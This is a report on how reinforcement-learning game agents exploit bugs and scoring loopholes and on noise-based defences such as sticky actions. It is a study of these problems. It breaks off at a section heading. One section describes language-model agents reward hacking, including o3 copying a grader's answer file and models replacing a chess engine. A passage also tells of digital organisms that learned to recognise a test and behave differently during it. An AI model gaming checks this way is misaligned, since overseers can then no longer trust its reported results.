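# Reward changes, control noise and jitter as defences against game agents that exploit unintended behaviour

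## What counts as exploiting unintended game behaviour?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that grades the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers often train such programs on video games, which are inexpensive to run and mostly keep a score already. A program that maximises points collects them any way it can, including through bugs, gaps in the scoring rules and timing no human could match. Developers have tried to prevent this by randomly disturbing the program's controls, making the controls slower or coarser, varying the game, changing the reward, and keeping the program's play close to human play. Which of these might work depends on the kind of behaviour it has to stop.

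### The loop between agent and game

An *agent* is the learned player. At each step it receives an *observation*, usually the picture on the screen, and chooses an *action*, such as a joystick direction or a key press. The rule by which it chooses is its *policy*. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, define a policy as a mapping from everything the agent has seen and done so far to a probability for each possible next action. The game executes the action, moves to a new state, and returns a new observation together with a *reward*, which is a single number. Then the loop starts again:

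observation → policy → action → game → reward and next observation

Much of the evidence on exploits comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, a research platform that offers dozens of Atari 2600 games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an episode as beginning when the platform resets the game and often ending when the player loses the last life. The agent's score is the plain sum of the rewards in that episode.

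During training, however, the agent usually maximises something slightly different. Most Atari agents weight a reward *k* steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is below 1, so that points now are worth more than points later. Some also keep only the sign of each reward (−1, 0 or 1), because reward sizes vary widely between games. A small reward for hitting a target would then count as much as a large bonus for finishing.

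This report therefore distinguishes three quantities. The *proxy reward* is the number the agent is trained to maximise. The *intended objective* is what the designers wanted, such as finishing a race; when an experiment measures it, it is also called the *true reward*. The *measured score* is the figure researchers report for the agent, and it may include points from behaviour nobody wanted. In the simplest set-ups, the proxy reward and the measured score are the same in-game points, which makes exploitation easy to miss.

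Researchers call the resulting failure *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*, and they have tried to define it exactly. On average, a policy π collects proxy reward P(π) and true reward T(π). Under a 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues, summarised in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a proxy is hackable if there are two policies π₁ and π₂ with P(π₁) > P(π₂) but T(π₁) < T(π₂), meaning that the proxy ranks a worse player above a better one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that we cannot infer from the existence of such a pair whether training will arrive at a bad policy.

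*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead defines hacking as occurring at any state and action where the proxy reward is far higher than the true reward. Comparing whole policies is probably more natural for games, since an exploit can consist of moves that each look ordinary.

### The boat that never finished

The best-known case, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, is of this sort. Most players take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

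The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets again and again, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

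In the notation above, π₁ is looping in the lagoon and π₂ is racing to the finish as intended. Someone who saw only the benchmark figure would have concluded that OpenAI had trained a better racer than the humans.

Accounts differ on where the points came from. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the targets as a case of *reward shaping*, which is extra reward for intermediate progress that makes a task easier to learn. According to OpenAI, the points were the game's score. This affects how the problem could be fixed, because a researcher who has added a bonus can remove it, but the OpenAI team had adopted the game's scoring as it stood and would have needed to write a new reward.

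CoastRunners is also not as unusual as its fame suggests. Machado and colleagues warn that in some Atari games an agent can maximise its score by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards while ignoring what people would consider the main goal. In NetHack, a dungeon game whose players must fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface, many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such anecdotes, that the organisers could not just reward victory because it is so rare that an agent would have had nothing to learn from.

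### Loopholes, faults and precision tricks

An *exploit* is behaviour that raises the measured score through a bug, loophole or precision trick the designers did not intend.

In a reward loophole, the game runs as its programmers built it, but the scoring rules reward the wrong behaviour. The lagoon loop and the NetHack camping are both reward loopholes.

A software fault is a defect in the game, its simulated physics or the wrapper (the code that connects the agent to the game). The reward itself may be sensible. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Agents in a hide-and-seek simulation learned to "surf" on boxes by exploiting a quirk in how the physics engine applied force.

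Precision tricks depend on the game being predictable or on reflexes that people lack. The version of the Atari platform that Machado and colleagues examined was fully deterministic. Every game started in the same state, and the state and the action together determined what happened next. An agent could therefore score highly by memorising one good sequence of actions, which is called *open-loop* play. In *closed-loop* play, the agent reacts to what it observes.

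Reflexes are a separate advantage. A game redraws its picture many times a second, and most agents hold each action for several of these frames, a setting called *frame skip*. Machado and colleagues give four or five frames as common values on Atari. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (2026) notes that an agent that decides on every frame gains a reaction time humans cannot match. At 30 frames per second, it can time a button press to within about 0.03 seconds whenever its policy selects one.

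Many exploits are simpler. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* studied a fighting game in which agents could beat the built-in scripted opponents by repeating the same action.

Loopholes and software faults are hard to separate. Dharna and colleagues classify a behaviour by how researchers usually fix it. They call it a loophole if the fix is to revise the reward, and a fault if the fix is to repair the environment. But the reward and the environment jointly specify the task, so the boundary is, in their words, "necessarily fuzzy". In one of their cases, agents playing the combat game StarCraft II learned to run out of the area in which they had control, so that the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the boundary logic, which makes this a software fault. If the researchers had instead subtracted points for leaving the area, Dharna and colleagues would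 have classified the same reward hacking as a loophole.

The CoastRunners exploit also depended on both the reward and the game's design. The agent earned reward for hitting targets, but its loop was possible only because the targets reappeared and there was a lagoon to circle in. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles on a course with a different layout.

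They also describe a stranger case, from NetHack, that doesn't fit any category. The task was to reach the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, an unprecedented rate, without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations, and a hallucinating player in NetHack sees every monster change shape at random from one step to the next. Eventually a nearby monster took on the Oracle's appearance, and the software that checked for success counted this as finding the Oracle. The hallucination worked as NetHack's designers intended and the check ran as written, so the exploit came from the combination of the two.

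The conditions an exploit relies on matter more than its label when choosing a defence. The lagoon loop relied on a scoring rule, a feature of the map and, to some degree, timing, though OpenAI does not say how exact the timing had to be.

### Who decides what is unintended?

Surprise alone does not make a move an exploit. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and its 37th move in the second game became famous. The move was a "shoulder hit", which players learn to make on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. David Silver of the AlphaGo team recalled, in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. DeepMind's page *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing the move at 1 in 10,000 and describes the move as pivotal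 to the win. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had defeated the year before, says on the online exhibition site Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human would ever have played it.

Yet hardly anyone would call Move 37 an exploit. The rules of Go allow it, and it helped to win the game, which is what DeepMind wanted. The proxy reward and the intended objective rose together, unlike in the lagoon, where only the proxy reward rose.

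Leike and colleagues accordingly draw the line by the user's intentions, which an agent would have to understand to tell a brilliant solution from a degenerate one. Krakovna and colleagues see no objective way to distinguish the two. They place Move 37 on the same spectrum as an agent that flips over a Lego brick to collect a reward meant for stacking it. They add that a loophole is a good sign for someone who is only testing whether a learning algorithm is powerful, because the algorithm has found a new way to achieve its specified objective.

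Relying on designers' intentions is also hard in practice, because designers rarely have an intention about a possibility that never occurred to them. OpenAI's team recognised circling in the lagoon as wrong only once they saw it.

Human players have argued for years about whether exploiting unintended behaviour is legitimate, and some of them think it is. Speedrunners try to complete a game as fast as possible, and their fastest categories allow glitches. Hemmingsen (2020), in *Code is Law*, argues that they treat a game's code as physics rather than as a set of rules. On this view, if a character can pass through a wall, the code permits it, and using the gap is more like inventing a new high-jump technique than like doping.

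In *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*, for example, speedrunners found a way to hijack the pointer that determines which code the game runs next and jump to the closing credits, which cut the record from around 53 minutes to 12. Speedrunners still count some methods as cheating, and they ban altered code, modified hardware and spliced recordings. They also ban the cheat codes that programmers deliberately built in, which Hemmingsen explains by arguing that such codes subvert nobody's intentions. He interprets defying the designers as the central value of speedrunning.

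Runs that exclude glitches still need a definition of a glitch. Ricksand, in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, adopts a YouTube commentator's distinction, in which a glitch is an unintended mechanic with an unintended result and an exploit is an intended mechanic with an unintended result. Letting a bomb blast carry the hero of a Zelda game across a gap is an exploit in this sense. The lagoon loop presumably is too, since somebody meant those targets to reappear. AI researchers use "exploit" for both kinds of behaviour.

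The speedrunning community for the Zelda game *Ocarina of Time* votes on which techniques to permit. Ricksand objects that this makes the rules arbitrary, because the same run could set a record or be void depending on its date. He would instead allow any technique that does not contradict what is physically possible in the game's fictional world. That rule may work well for speedrunners, but it is of little help to someone training an agent, because it would allow a boat in CoastRunners to go round in circles.

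A game's designers do not always give a clear answer either. In the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, players can slide across the ground by dodging into it at an angle, a trick known as the wavedash. Some critics call it cheating, but according to Critical Video Game Studies' *mechanics exploits and glitches oh my*, the lead designer acknowledged it around the game's release and said he used it himself.

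Whether an agent's behaviour is unintended therefore depends on what the people who set its task intended. The Vice City glitch would be a success for a team building a speedrunning agent, but a failure for a team that wants an agent to test the missions as ordinary players would experience them. Each team has to state its goal before it can call a score inflated.

### Where a defence can act

Each defence changes one part of the loop between agent and game. The table covers the controls first, then the game, the reward and the policy.

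| Place on the loop | What the developer changes | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What happens to an action on its way into the game | *Control noise*: random changes to which action the game executes. *Jitter*: random changes to when an action takes effect. *Sticky actions*: with a fixed probability, the *stickiness*, the game repeats the previous action instead of executing the new one. |
| Control | How many choices the agent has, and how often | *Control precision*: how finely an agent can set the size and timing of its actions. A longer frame skip lowers it. |
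| Simulated game | The physics, layout or starting state, which can vary from one episode to the next | *World model*: a neural network that imitates a game and inside which an agent can train. |
| Goal | The reward or the rules | Reward shaping belongs here, as a change that can also create loopholes. |
| Choice of policy | Which behaviours the agent may select from | *Quantilizer*: an agent that picks at random from the top fraction *q* of a set of demonstrated behaviours, ranked by proxy reward. |

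After the CoastRunners result, OpenAI suggested imitating human demonstrations, asking people to rate the agent's episodes, and inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. These proposals all concern the goal or the choice of policy, and none adds noise to the boat's controls or slows them down.

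## Why would noise or coarse control stop an exploit?

To correct a faulty reward, a developer has to know what is wrong with it. Noise and coarse control, however, might stop an exploit that nobody has foreseen. This assumes that exploits need more precise inputs than intended play does. If so, a disturbance that ordinary play can tolerate will make the exploit fail, and the agent will learn to do something else.

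However, training can favour even a very unreliable exploit if it pays enough, or if failing costs little.

### A model of a fragile exploit

A small model shows how these factors combine. It is this report's own, and it is simpler than any real game. Suppose an exploit needs *k* exact inputs, and noise spoils each of them independently with probability *p*. One spoiled input ruins the attempt. An attempt then succeeds with probability

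s = (1 − p)^k

Let *B* be the score when the exploit succeeds, *L* the score after a failed attempt, and *V* the score of intended play. For an agent that maximises its average score, the exploit stops paying when

sB + (1 − s)L < V, or equivalently s < (V − L) / (B − L)

If p = 0.25, B = 1,000,000, L = 5,000 and V = 15,000, the exploit breaks even at a success rate of about 1 percent. The values of B, L and V are roughly the scores in a real case from the Atari game Q\*bert, discussed below.

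| Exact inputs (*k*) | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Average score from one attempt | Chance of at least one success in 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.7% | 241,000 | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 61,000 | 90% |
| 15 | 1.3% | 18,300 | 42% |
| 16 | 1.0% | 14,970 | 33% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 8,200 | 12% |

When an exploit needs ten exact inputs, noise ruins more than 94 percent of attempts, but the exploit still averages about 61,000 points, four times as much as intended play. Its average falls below that of intended play only when it needs at least 16 inputs. A developer who watched ten episodes of the ten-input exploit would have a 56 percent chance of seeing only failures, and might conclude that the noise had worked.

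The result depends heavily on how many points the exploit earns. If it earned 20,000 points instead of a million, it would not be worth attempting if it required even two exact inputs. Noise is therefore much better at stopping exploits that raise the score a little than those that raise it enormously.

Noise also affects intended play, so *V* should be the score of intended play under the same noise. If *V* fell from 15,000 to 10,000, the million-point exploit would remain worthwhile unless it needed at least 19 exact inputs. This defence is poorly suited to games where small errors lower the score throughout play.

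Assuming that one spoiled input ruins the whole exploit overstates how well noise works as a defence. An agent that reacts to what it observes can often correct a slip, in which case only the steps it cannot redo count towards *k*. Sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the previous action, also do no harm when the agent wanted to repeat it anyway. For both reasons, *k* is usually smaller than the number of button presses in the exploit.

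### How coarse control differs

Noise makes an exact input unreliable, and coarse control can make it impossible. Suppose a trick works only if the agent presses a button within a window of *w* frames, but the agent can act only once every *f* frames. If the window's timing is random relative to the agent's decision points, the agent can act within it with probability w/f, or with certainty if *w* is at least as large as *f*. For a one-frame window and a frame skip of four, the probability is one in four.

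In a deterministic game, though, the same actions always open the window on the same frame, so a given approach works either every time or never. If one approach fails, the agent may find another that moves the window onto one of its decision points. A longer frame skip therefore blocks the exploit completely unless training finds such an approach.

Coarse control would probably have stopped one of the exploits in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects reports from researchers who breed programs by mutation and selection. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that were supposed to learn to swim. His simulator made larger errors when bodies moved faster, and some creatures gained energy from those errors by twitching small body parts quickly. If they had been unable to change direction that fast, they would presumably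 have had to swim. The actual remedy was a patch to the simulator.

### What retries do to the odds

The break-even calculation allows one attempt per episode, but many games allow more. If the agent can make 40 attempts without penalty, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^40. With ten exact inputs, where s is 5.6 percent, that chance is about 90 percent. With 16 inputs, where a single attempt is no longer worthwhile, it is still 33 percent.

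If the agent really loses nothing by failing, the exploit remains worth trying unless noise makes it certain to fail. The agent can try 40 times and, if every attempt fails, go back to intended play and collect 15,000 points. With 16 exact inputs, that policy averages about 342,000 points. The loss from failing, V − L, is what makes the exploit unattractive, so noise should work better against an exploit that risks the agent's last life than against one it can attempt again a second later.

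An agent may play hundreds of thousands of episodes during training, so an exploit that works once in a hundred attempts will still work many times if the agent keeps trying it. Noise makes the first discovery rarer and the reward signal less consistent. This could keep an agent from learning a long and difficult trick, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Learning systems can also get past a randomised defence by behaving randomly themselves. Lehman and colleagues recount how the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction. He tested each mutant in isolation and eliminated it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Because the test inputs never changed, the organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. Ofria then drew the inputs at random from the same distribution as in the organisms' normal environment. This helped, but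 reproduction rates kept rising because organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time. An organism that performed such a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and could then outbreed its competitors. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

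### The Q\*bert bug

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play it. This method makes many randomly altered copies of a network, has each copy play, and combines the best ones into the next version.

One of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' networks completed the first level of Q\*bert and then kept jumping from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million before the episode's time limit. The researchers could not say why. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous best score was around 24,000, and the game's counter, which goes no higher than 99,999, rolled over many times. The BBC's *AI finds novel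 way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* quotes Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, saying the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right". He doubted that the arcade version would do the same.

The experiment already included a mild defence against memorised play. Each episode, in training and in evaluation, began with a random number of idle actions, up to 30. Machado and colleagues object to random starts because the rest of the game stays deterministic, so algorithms that memorise action sequences still perform well. They name Q\*bert as a game where an agent can exploit a bug with a perfectly timed sequence of actions.

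The results of *Back to Basics* support this objection. After an hour of training, each of three networks got the same score in all 30 of its Q\*bert evaluation episodes, so the random starts did not affect its score.

After five hours, the three training runs averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points. The first was the run with the bug, and its spread of ±433,050 was larger than its mean. The network failed to trigger the bug in 22 of 30 evaluation episodes, all of which ended with a low score. If those episodes averaged around 5,000 points, the other eight must have averaged about 970,000, which would also explain the spread.

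Random starts thus made the exploit unreliable but still worth using. It succeeded in 27 percent of episodes, and on these figures it needed to succeed in only about 1.2 percent to match the next-best network's mean score. This result depends on comparing means, since a comparison of medians would have ignored the eight huge scores.

The training method also gave unreliable exploits a good chance of surviving. In each round, 798 altered networks played one episode each, and the method combined the top 50, giving more weight to higher ranks. If half of the networks attempted the ten-input exploit from the table and the other half played as intended for 15,000 points, about 22 attempts would succeed. Those 22 networks would take the top places and about 79 percent of the total weight, even though nearly 95 percent of the attempts had failed.

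Noise that spoils each exact input a quarter of the time would cut a 27 percent success rate to below 1.2 percent only if the exploit needed at least 11 exact inputs. The bug probably does not depend on that many. In a thread on the AtariAge forum opened by mckafka99 (2018), one player reported triggering it on a real console by following the agent's route, pausing for a split second when the level ended, and then moving. Another remembered setting it off by accident, though never consistently, by tugging at the joystick during the end-of-level bonus.

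These are players' own reports, but they are evidence against the BBC's statement that no human is believed to have found the trick. They also suggest that the trick does not require especially precise timing. The agent managed it while choosing an action only every fourth frame, or about 15 times a second.

### Exploits that tolerate errors

Chrabaszcz and colleagues found a second exploit in Q\*bert that requires much less precision. The agent waited until an enemy was right next to it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned points, and the agent kept repeating this. *Back to Basics* attributes the loop to the extra life that the points earned. Lehman and colleagues instead attribute it to an already known bug that kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life.

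A player in the AtariAge thread agrees with the second explanation and says that the trick works every time. He also describes a less reliable version, in which the player lures the enemy to the top of the pyramid and then hops back and forth near the bottom until it jumps off by itself. The enemy may not jump at first, but it eventually will if given enough chances. Because players can retry without penalty, they can make up for the low success rate.

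In a scoring loop, an error usually loses the agent only one reward or one cycle. An agent that misses a quarter of its targets still collects three quarters of the points, whereas at the same error rate an exploit that needs ten exact inputs would work only 5.6 percent as often. Noise could still make the loop score less than intended play if its advantage is small, as in CoastRunners, where it beat human scores by 20 percent. But the same noise would also have made it harder to steer round the course.

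Other exploits involve hardly any input for noise to disturb. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student competition for programs that played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One program learned to request a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match. Any sufficiently distant square would have worked, so a small random shift in the move would not have stopped the exploit.

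Sims had a similar problem when he rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground. They evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Noise in their joints would have done little to prevent this, because the speed came from the shape of the body. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its movement.

### Agents that reason in text

A language-model agent reasons in text and then issues a command, for example to open a file or run a program. Three studies from 2026 measured how often such agents exploit their tasks. None used a video game or added control noise, but they give some idea of how the exploits work and whether noise would affect them.

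The exploits rarely need exact timing, and they can be shorter than the honest solution. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to find certain entries in a large log. The honest route took about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 used two calls to list the task's folder, where it found the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copy them.

In this case, noise could favour the exploit. If each call had a 25 percent chance of failing permanently, the two-call exploit would succeed 56 percent of the time and the eight-call honest route only 10 percent. Real agents can usually repeat a failed call, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but noise would still disrupt the longer route more.

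Thaman's own results are consistent with this. He compared standard tasks with harder versions that offered the same opportunities to exploit. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones, and all 13 models exploited the harder tasks more often. o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. The harder versions also had decoys and tighter limits on time and memory, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the number of steps.

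More reasoning doesn't reliably prevent exploits either. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings. In one, a sales assistant could meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a programming problem included a test with a wrong answer. Every model exploited most of the settings at least some of the time.

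The same study compared four pairs of openly available models and found that exploit rates were 32 to 170 percent higher after reinforcement learning for reasoning than before it. Giving a trained model more room to reason had a weaker effect. All the models exploited more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases, and each model had at least one setting where the rate fell.

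Agents often seem to recognise the exploit. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents data-modelling tasks containing shortcuts that raised the public test score but failed on hidden data. Two of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also judged the results, and on average they classified 57.1 percent of runs as reward hacking. A judge from outside the seven classified 59.5 percent that way. In the runs that both original judges classified as reward hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88 percent of the time, for instance by naming the shortcut. Explicitly warning agents against the shortcuts lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

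Thaman found a stated rationale in 72 percent of exploits by models that reveal their reasoning, but these rationales usually presented the exploit as a sensible way to save effort. Written reasoning may also misrepresent how a model reached its decision, so the 72 percent figure doesn't prove intent.

Exploit rates vary too much between studies to give a general estimate of how prone language models are to exploiting tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 never exploited Thaman's standard tasks, while its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had the highest rate in *BAITBENCH*, at 76.1 percent. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, since Prasad and colleagues planted an attractive shortcut in each *BAITBENCH* task.

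Retries matter for these agents as well. Prasad and colleagues observed that the same agent sometimes took a shortcut and sometimes ignored it on tasks with the same structure. The average exploit rate in Thaman's ordinary environment was 6.5 percent. If runs are independent, 40 runs at that rate would have a 93 percent chance of including at least one exploit, and someone who kept only the highest-scoring run could well end up keeping an exploit.

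An agent with access to files may not need to exploit the game through its moves. Prasad and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which language models replaced a chess engine with a dummy program. Random changes to the moves would not have prevented that.

Thaman reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent with a combination of changes to the environment, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. One change randomised intermediate outputs, but the largest individual reductions in exploits came from stricter checks around the grading (41.5 percent) and restricted access to files (36.9 percent). When Thaman removed the folder containing the grader's answers, o3 solved the log task without an exploit.

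## How is noise added to an agent's inputs, and what does it do to scores?

Researchers began adding noise to the controls of Atari agents because some agents were memorising the games. The field came to recommend a method called sticky actions, which delays some inputs by a frame or two. This ruins memorised play but usually lowers scores much less for agents that react to the screen. No published experiment seems to test directly whether sticky actions also stop an agent from using a bug.

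### Why an emulator rewards memorised play

The Atari 2600 console had no source of true randomness. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that games calculated random-looking numbers from a starting value fixed in the cartridge. Programmers made the game advance this calculation once per frame, even on the title screen. People took different amounts of time to start playing, so the numbers differed from one game to the next.

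An emulator, a program that imitates the console, removes this variation because an agent can press its first button on the same frame every time. Memorised, open-loop play can therefore work in the Arcade Learning Environment.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, an algorithm designed to exploit determinism. The Brute stores its experience as a tree whose branches are sequences of actions and observations. After each episode, it works back from the end of the newest branch and records the best score it has reached from each point. In the next episode it follows the best branch, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. It takes random actions less often at points it has visited many times, so it rarely changes the opening of a run that has repeatedly gone well.

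In a deterministic game, the Brute can predict the exact result of an action at a given point after trying it there once, without learning anything about what the picture means. Machado and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 Atari games.

### How sticky actions work

Sticky actions make an exact repetition unlikely. On every frame, a random draw decides whether the agent's new action gets through to the game:

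A_t = a_t with probability 1 − ς, or A_{t−1} with probability ς

Here a_t is the action the agent chose for frame t, A_t is the action the game executes, and ς (sigma) is the stickiness. Machado and colleagues set ς to 0.25 in their benchmark.

With probability ς, the game repeats the old action instead of taking the new one, then draws again on the next frame. The chance of exactly *k* repeats before the new action takes effect is therefore ς^k(1 − ς). Machado, Bellemare and colleagues mistakenly gave this as (1 − ς)^k ς in their 2017 preprint, but the formula is correct in the 2018 journal version. Once the new action has taken effect, stickiness has no further effect until the agent switches to a different one.

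With ς = 0.25, most inputs arrive on time and few arrive more than two frames late:

| Delay before a new action takes effect | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 1 frame | 18.8% |
| 2 frames | 4.7% |
| 3 frames | 1.2% |
| 4 frames or more | 0.4% |

Sticky actions delay a new action by a third of a frame on average, or less than six milliseconds at the Atari's 60 frames per second. If the agent holds each action for four frames, the game skips a new action entirely only about 0.4 percent of the time. Otherwise it executes the action at most three frames late. Sticky actions therefore mainly disturb tricks that depend on an exact frame.

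Exploits succeed much more often if they tolerate slightly late inputs. If an exploit needs ten changes of input and each has to land on an exact frame, all ten will do so in about 6 percent of attempts. The success rate rises to 52 percent if each change can be one frame late, and to 96 percent if each can be three frames late. With the Q\*bert scores used earlier, an exploit that needs exact timing stops being worthwhile at 16 inputs, while one that tolerates a single frame of delay stops being worthwhile only at 72.

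Hausknecht and Stone point out that sticky actions also have no effect on an agent that always chooses the same action. The fighting-game agents that beat scripted opponents by repeating one move could have kept winning that way under sticky actions.

The frequency of the random draw also matters. If a developer drew once per decision instead of once per frame, a changed action would miss its whole four-frame window 25 percent of the time, 64 times as often as with per-frame draws. Two experiments could therefore both report a stickiness of 0.25 but disturb their agents to very different degrees.

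### The Brute with and without noise

Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and two learning agents on five games for 50 million frames, with ς = 0 and with ς = 0.25. One learning agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates from the screen how many points each action will eventually bring. The other, Sarsa, was a simpler learner that used hand-designed features of the screen image. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, from 24 runs each for the Brute and Sarsa and five for DQN.

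| Game | The Brute, without → with sticky actions | Sarsa, without → with | DQN, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

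The Brute beat both learning agents in Asterix and Space Invaders when there was no noise. Adding noise cut its score by 96 percent in Asterix and 90 percent in Space Invaders, and it came last in all five games.

The Brute trained under the noise, so it had a chance to adapt. But an input that lands on a different frame can change the picture, which puts the Brute on a new branch where it has no information. If a good run involves 100 changes of action, the chance that all of them land on time in a second attempt is about one in three trillion.

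Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute's scores fell substantially. That is fair for DQN, whose scores changed by between −11 and +2 percent, but less so for Sarsa, which lost between 10 and 19 percent in every game except Freeway. With 24 runs, Sarsa's losses in Asterix and Space Invaders are too large to be explained by chance. Sticky actions were designed partly so that an algorithm that doesn't rely on determinism would lose nothing, and they seem to achieve this only approximately.

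The same paper reports DQN and Sarsa scores under sticky actions for 60 games. The two agents scored lower than in previously published results only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong. Lower scores in Breakout and Pong are not surprising, because the player has to move a paddle to meet the ball in time.

This experiment shows that sticky actions defeat memorisation, but it did not involve a known bug. The Brute failed because it couldn't respond to unexpected events. An agent that triggers a bug by watching the screen and reacting is more like DQN, whose score fell only a little.

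### Other ways to add randomness

Random idle starts, like those in the Q\*bert experiment, are the least intrusive alternative because the agent has full control after the opening. Machado and colleagues report that these starts have no effect in Freeway and that methods like the Brute still perform well with them.

Hausknecht and Stone tested two neural networks on 61 games. One had evolved in undisturbed games and was known to memorise action sequences, and the other had evolved with a 0.5 percent chance of a random action on each frame. Adding up to 499 idle actions at the start changed the memorising network's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero with or without them.

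However, that agent had never encountered a delayed start. An agent that trains with idle starts could learn a separate sequence for each one, since the common limit of 30 idle actions allows only 31 starting points. Hausknecht and Stone suspected that long idle starts were too harsh, because they also greatly lowered the scores of the agent that had evolved with noise.

Human starts vary the opening more. The experimenter picks the starting state at random from positions in a person's game. This tests an agent in very different situations, but the choice of positions can bias the scores. In Pong, for example, an agent that begins late in the game can't score the full 21 points. As with idle starts, an agent can still carry out a perfectly timed trick later in the episode.

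Throughout an episode, the game can have a small chance of replacing the agent's choice with a legal action picked uniformly at random. Hausknecht and Stone found that a probability of 0.5 percent per frame, or about one random action every three seconds, was enough to ruin the memorising agent's play. Randomly repeating the previous action ruined it just as effectively, but had very little effect on the agent that had evolved with noise. Two years later, Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as a standard.

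Repeating the previous action is less disruptive than substituting a random one. In Q\*bert, for example, hopping off the edge of the pyramid loses a life. If the character is standing safely on an edge cube and the agent chooses to do nothing, a uniformly random action could make it jump off. Sticky actions only repeat the action the game has just executed, so they would keep the character in place if the agent was already doing nothing on the previous frame.

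Random delays are more dangerous at the edge than sticky actions, even though both make inputs late. Suppose the agent is hopping towards the edge and needs to stop. Under sticky actions, it can switch to doing nothing before it lands, and the old action is very unlikely to continue long enough to carry it over. Under a random delay, the game keeps executing the old action until the delay ends, whatever the agent does. Random delays are therefore likely to disrupt exploits more, but they will also cause more accidents in ordinary play.

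Random frame skips, implemented in OpenAI's widely used Gym collection of training environments, vary how long each action lasts. They never change which action the agent takes, but the agent can't react to anything that happens while an action is running. Its actions still take effect immediately, which Machado and colleagues consider a drawback because it gives the agent a perfect reaction time. An exploit that needs a single press at the right moment could survive if the agent happens to choose an action at that moment, but one that needs a long, exactly timed sequence probably would not.

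Some environments are unpredictable without added noise. In StarCraft, Minecraft and robotics, the delay in messages between the agent and the environment varies. This discourages memorisation, but researchers on different hardware can't reproduce each other's conditions, and with a fast enough connection the game becomes deterministic. Hausknecht and Stone suggest that two-player games may be the best long-term solution for Atari, since the opponent would provide the randomness.

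### One policy under three kinds of noise

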